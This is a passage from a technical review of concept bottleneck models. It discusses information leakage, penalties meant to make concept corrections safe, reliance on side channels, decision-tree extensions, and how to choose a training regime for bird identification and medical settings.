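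These examples don't show how common the practice is. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues still described progress on the bird dataset as higher task and concept accuracy, the same way researchers judge ordinary classifiers. *Measuring What Matters* found that 72 of the 123 papers it counted on concept bottleneck models since 2020 used that dataset.

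## When leakage may be worth accepting, and which training regime to choose

Researchers who agree on how leakage arises still disagree about whether a leaky model is worth using. Parisini and colleagues take the stricter view, concluding that a leaky model may be unsafe for decisions such as planning cancer treatment. In their example, a model has separate concepts for a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far the cancer has spread). The two are correlated, so the output for grade can contain information about stage. Doctors define and assess grade and stage separately and need both to plan treatment, so a doctor who reads that output as grade alone could be misled.

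Parisini and colleagues advise developers to test first whether the concept list is complete. If it isn't, and no further annotated concepts are available, they advise concluding that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model with that dataset. But they accept that soft joint models often can't avoid leakage, and that some leakage may be tolerable in some uses, particularly at a high λ, where the head may rely mainly on the concepts.

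Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. If most real concept lists are incomplete, a rule against using concept models with incomplete lists would prevent the use of these models in most real tasks.

### The defence of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't claim that leakage is harmless. The paper distinguishes interconcept leakage from task leakage, the two kinds that ICL and CTL measure. It defends task leakage that supplies what the concept list lacks, provided that corrections still work. It calls this benign leakage and defines it with two conditions. Split the representation of each concept j into the part that a correction overwrites, $\bar c_j$, and a remainder $r_j$, and write r for all the remainders together. The conditions are

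$$I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c) \quad \text{(sufficiency)}$$

$$I(y; \bar c_j \mid r_j, \hat c_{-j}) \approx I(y; c_j \mid c_{-j}) \quad \text{(localization)}$$

where −j means every concept except j. Sufficiency means that the remainders contain all the label information that the image has and the true concepts lack. (Almudévar and colleagues use "sufficient" for a different property, which concerns information about the concept.) Localization means that a concept's own contribution to the label is in the part that a correction changes.

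In the fur-and-tail example, a hybrid model could meet both conditions by encoding "cat" or "dog" in an extra unlabelled output. A standard bottleneck can encode that information only in the fur and tail values, so correcting those values erases it. The defence therefore applies mainly to hybrid and embedding models, and much less to ordinary joint models whose concept probabilities also carry label information.

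To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term L_int to the joint loss. This is the penalty mentioned earlier for label errors that remain after full replacement. The head then receives c and r, and the lowest cross-entropy it can reach is

$$H(y \mid c, r) = H(y \mid c) - I(y; r \mid c)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so lowering this loss raises the second term, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. L_int doesn't enforce localization directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the supplied value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

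The main experiment used bird photos and 22 concepts, drawn from 7 of the 28 groups of related attributes, chosen at random. Without L_int, several leaky models, including a joint logit model and a hybrid with 500 unlabelled outputs, barely improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts. With L_int, they all improved. The hybrid's accuracy before corrections was 73.3%, against 47.6% for the independent model. After several corrections, it was also more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected.

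Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the two heads used the concepts similarly. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's five largest weights for each species were also among the independent model's top five, close to the 4.45 that two independent models shared. A hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01.

In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but replaced 22 of its internal values with true concepts during training and penalized the label errors that followed. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the 22 values came to predict their concepts with an AUC of about 81%.

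The results were similar on four other datasets. On one, which included only 9 of 85 animal attributes, joint models with a standard soft bottleneck and L_int started out more accurate than independent models but became less accurate as corrections erased the leaked information. This supports defending leakage only in models that store the extra information separately.

### What users cannot see

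These experiments show that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless. A harder objection to answer is that users can't see what the leaked information contributes to a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

The first half of that reply confuses explaining the label with explaining the prediction. With 22 bird concepts, a hard independent model often predicts the wrong species because the concepts don't determine the right one. Its prediction still depends only on 22 yes-or-no values, so a user can trace exactly how the model reached it. The hybrid model is right more often, but a user who sees the same 22 values can't tell whether they produced the answer.

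The comparison of weights doesn't settle this either, because it leaves out the combined effect of the smaller weights. Five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' score, while 500 unlabelled outputs that each contribute 0.1 can add 50.

The accuracy figures give a rough minimum for how much the hybrid's unlabelled outputs contribute. Suppose that without them, the hybrid would be no more accurate than the independent model. Its accuracy would then fall from 73.3% to 47.6% or less, so its prediction would change for at least a quarter of the photos.

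*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this reliance directly by replacing the side channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits, where the concepts determine the answer and the head was flexible enough to compute it.

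Debot and Marra also add a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the side channel. On the digit task, models with flexible heads then became accurate without using the side channel. For a linear model predicting whether people in celebrity photos were young, the penalty barely changed accuracy (84.75% with it, 84.94% without) but moved the largest weights from unlabelled outputs to concepts such as grey hair. Randomly switching off the side channel during training, as Kalampalikis and colleagues do, reduced reliance on it less than the penalty did.

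A developer can remove some hidden reliance on the side channel with almost no loss of accuracy, but removing the rest lowers accuracy when concepts are missing. Debot and Marra's score measures how often the side channel changes the answer, but not what information it carries. They also note that a model can respond well to corrections while still relying on its side channel, so good results after corrections don't rule out hidden reliance.

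### Partial corrections can still do harm

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, qualified the defence further by proving that sufficiency and localization don't guarantee safe corrections. Even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency is as close to exact as one likes, correcting a concept can increase the squared error by an arbitrarily large amount.

Correcting a concept can make a prediction worse when it gives the head an unfamiliar combination of inputs. Suppose a hybrid model's encoder misses bone spurs in one kind of x-ray, and an unlabelled output identifies those x-rays. The head can learn that "no spur" together with that output means severe disease. If a radiologist then corrects the spur value, the head receives a combination it has rarely seen, and its prediction may get worse.

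L_int trains the head on cases where every concept is correct, but a user with 50 concepts to check will probably correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without L_int, correcting every concept increased the average label loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it reduced the loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was higher at some point than it had been before any corrections. Harm was also greater when the concept list left out more of what the task needed.

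A second penalty, L_mono, applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the label loss. Adding it reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%. Any increase counts as harmful, however small, and the largest increase along each order fell from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. These losses are averages over many photos, so they could hide large errors on individual ones.

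### What a gap between soft and hard accuracy can reveal

Mahinpei and colleagues take a middle position, treating leakage as a problem but also using it to find faults in the concept list. If a head predicts the label better from soft concepts than from hard ones, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, as in their parity experiment, where the concepts were digits that never appeared in the data. The developer should then look for new concepts. Alternatively, the concepts may be relevant but too coarse, in which case experts could help divide them into more useful ones.

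The gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how much the concept list is missing, because soft accuracy also depends on choices such as the encoder's output function. A linear head can produce a gap even when the list is complete, as it did for Parisini and colleagues, so a developer should first try a more flexible head on the true concepts. A small gap can also be misleading, because a high λ can stop soft models from making up for missing concepts. A sequential model, or a joint one with a lower λ, would be more likely to reveal that concepts are missing.

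### Confining leakage to parts of a decision tree

Most of these methods allow leakage throughout a model or try to remove it everywhere, but Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow it only where the true concepts can't separate the examples any further. They first train a decision tree on true 0/1 concepts. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, a group of examples that the tree doesn't split again. They then try to split each leaf using the encoder's probabilities for concepts already on that path. The minimum group size stays the same, so any new split must come from the extra information in the probabilities. The reduction in label entropy at each new split estimates the leakage there.

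Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested this on handwritten digits described by measurements such as thickness and length, on birds with 45 concepts, and on predicting death in intensive care from 18 concepts about organ failure. The "extended" models below are hard trees with extra splits. The sequential extension uses probabilities that they calibrated to match how often each concept is present. The joint extension uses probabilities from a joint encoder with λ = 0.1.

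| Model | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tree | 47.20% | 46.51% | 81.65% |
| Independent tree | 47.20% | 46.51% | 81.65% |
| Hard tree, sequential extension | 49.62% | 47.39% | 82.05% |
| Sequential tree | 48.42% | 55.59% | 83.05% |
| Hard tree, joint extension | 83.16% | 56.55% | 82.55% |
| Ordinary network | 99.99% | 84.35% | 92.74% |

The hard and independent trees have identical accuracy, probably because a tree trained on 0s and 1s splits at 0.5, which has the same effect as rounding the probabilities. The joint extension raised accuracy by 36 points on digits, but its encoder predicted fewer concepts correctly (83.4% against 89.9%). On the intensive care data, the training regime made little difference. Every tree's accuracy was about 10 points below the ordinary network's, so the concepts left out a good deal of information that leakage didn't recover.

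Ragkousis and Parbhoo also changed the head of the hard bird model, replacing the tree with a neural network that produces logical rules. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 56.1%, about as much as it did with sequential training. But on incomplete concept lists, the rules extracted from sequential versions of that network matched its predictions only 47% to 78% of the time, whereas a tree's rules always match its predictions.

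Ragkousis and Parbhoo give users three options:

- The hard tree alone gives the most reliable explanation, and predicts the most common label in each leaf.
- The sequential extension is more accurate, and its probabilities still reflect the encoder's confidence.
- The joint extension gives the highest accuracy, but its probabilities are harder to interpret.

The second option is appealing because it can produce rules that make sense to a person. The hard tree couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, so the extension added a split on whether the encoder was at least 70% confident that the breast had a solid pattern. The encoder was usually less confident for red-bellied birds, whose breasts often have orange spots. An intensive-care tree with smaller groups produced a much stranger rule, in which patients were more likely to survive if the encoder was over 90% confident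 that their kidneys were in severe condition. Ragkousis and Parbhoo attribute such rules to noisy annotations. Their method makes the leakage visible, but the user still has to judge whether it makes sense.

The later work on corrections gives a reason to be cautious about these extensions. If the recorded value for both woodpeckers is "solid", a user who corrects a red-bellied bird's 0.65 to 1 raises it above the 70% threshold, and the tree then misclassifies the bird as red-headed. The extensions may therefore be more suitable for people who read explanations than for people who correct concepts.

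### Penalizing leakage in joint training

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps joint training but adds a penalty to the loss: the squared difference between the label information in the predicted and true concepts. It estimates that information from smooth curves fitted to the concept outputs, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty. The model also has a more flexible head, which learns a separate curve for each concept and class. On news articles with photos, the penalty cut CTL by almost three quarters with little loss of accuracy. On a 15-species bird task, the full model was 79.3% accurate with a CTL of 0.026, compared with 66.2% and 0.032 for an independent model. With a larger image network, it was again more accurate (85.3% against 72.3%) but leaked more (0.045 against 0.025). On the news task, it was the only method tested whose accuracy consistently improved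 with corrections. That improvement is better evidence than the low CTL, because a score is less trustworthy when the model was trained to lower it, and CTL can miss information spread across several outputs.

### Complete concepts and frequent correction

Independent training is the best-supported choice when radiologists routinely check a knee model's findings and the list of findings covers everything the grade depends on. The independent knee models had the lowest error after correction, and hard models lost no accuracy when the concept list was complete and the head could represent the rule.

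The head should be flexible enough to predict the label from the true concepts. If a linear head isn't, choosing one anyway so that people can read its weights is a value judgement about which kind of transparency matters more. If users will rarely correct the predicted concepts, sequential training becomes more attractive, because its head adapts to the encoder's mistakes.

### Incomplete concepts with accuracy as the priority

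For a birdwatching app with 22 concepts, independent training loses too much accuracy. The evidence favours joint training with separate unlabelled outputs and L_int, plus L_mono if users will correct only a few concepts. An ordinary joint bottleneck may also be accurate, but corrections can erase the information it depends on. A developer should measure how much the model relies on its unlabelled outputs, and try Debot and Marra's penalty to see how much of that reliance is unnecessary. If nobody will read or correct the concepts, an ordinary network is simpler.

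Putting accuracy first is a value judgement. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies to support it, but people's general preferences don't determine what a particular decision requires. A wrong species name in an app does little harm, so most users would probably accept an answer they can't fully trace.

### Incomplete concepts in a high-risk setting

If the same gap appeared in a model for cancer treatment, the first step would be to look for the missing concepts with clinicians' help. If they can't be found, raising λ isn't a dependable fix. The evidence shows that missing concepts usually increase leakage, and that they make harmful corrections more likely in hybrid models.

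The correction experiments here don't show that doctors make worse decisions with a leaky model than with a less accurate transparent one, because they replaced predictions with recorded labels and didn't study doctors at work. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that safety concerns, such as failures when the data change, are legitimate, but sets them aside because they aren't specific to concept models. The defence of leakage is therefore weakest in medicine.

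Parisini and colleagues' advice against using a concept model here rests partly on that evidence and partly on a judgement that hidden reasons are unacceptable when the stakes are high. A hospital that shares this judgement could use a hard, independently trained model and send the cases its concepts can't separate to a specialist, though the model would then settle fewer cases. A hospital that gives more weight to accuracy could use a hybrid model and have a doctor review every case where the prediction changes when the unlabelled outputs are removed. The doctor would know that hidden information had changed the prediction, but not what that information was.

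The choice also depends on what the hospital would use instead. If that is an ordinary network, rejecting the hybrid doesn't make the hospital's decisions more transparent. The hybrid at least shows some findings that a doctor can check, though the doctor may mistake them for the whole explanation.
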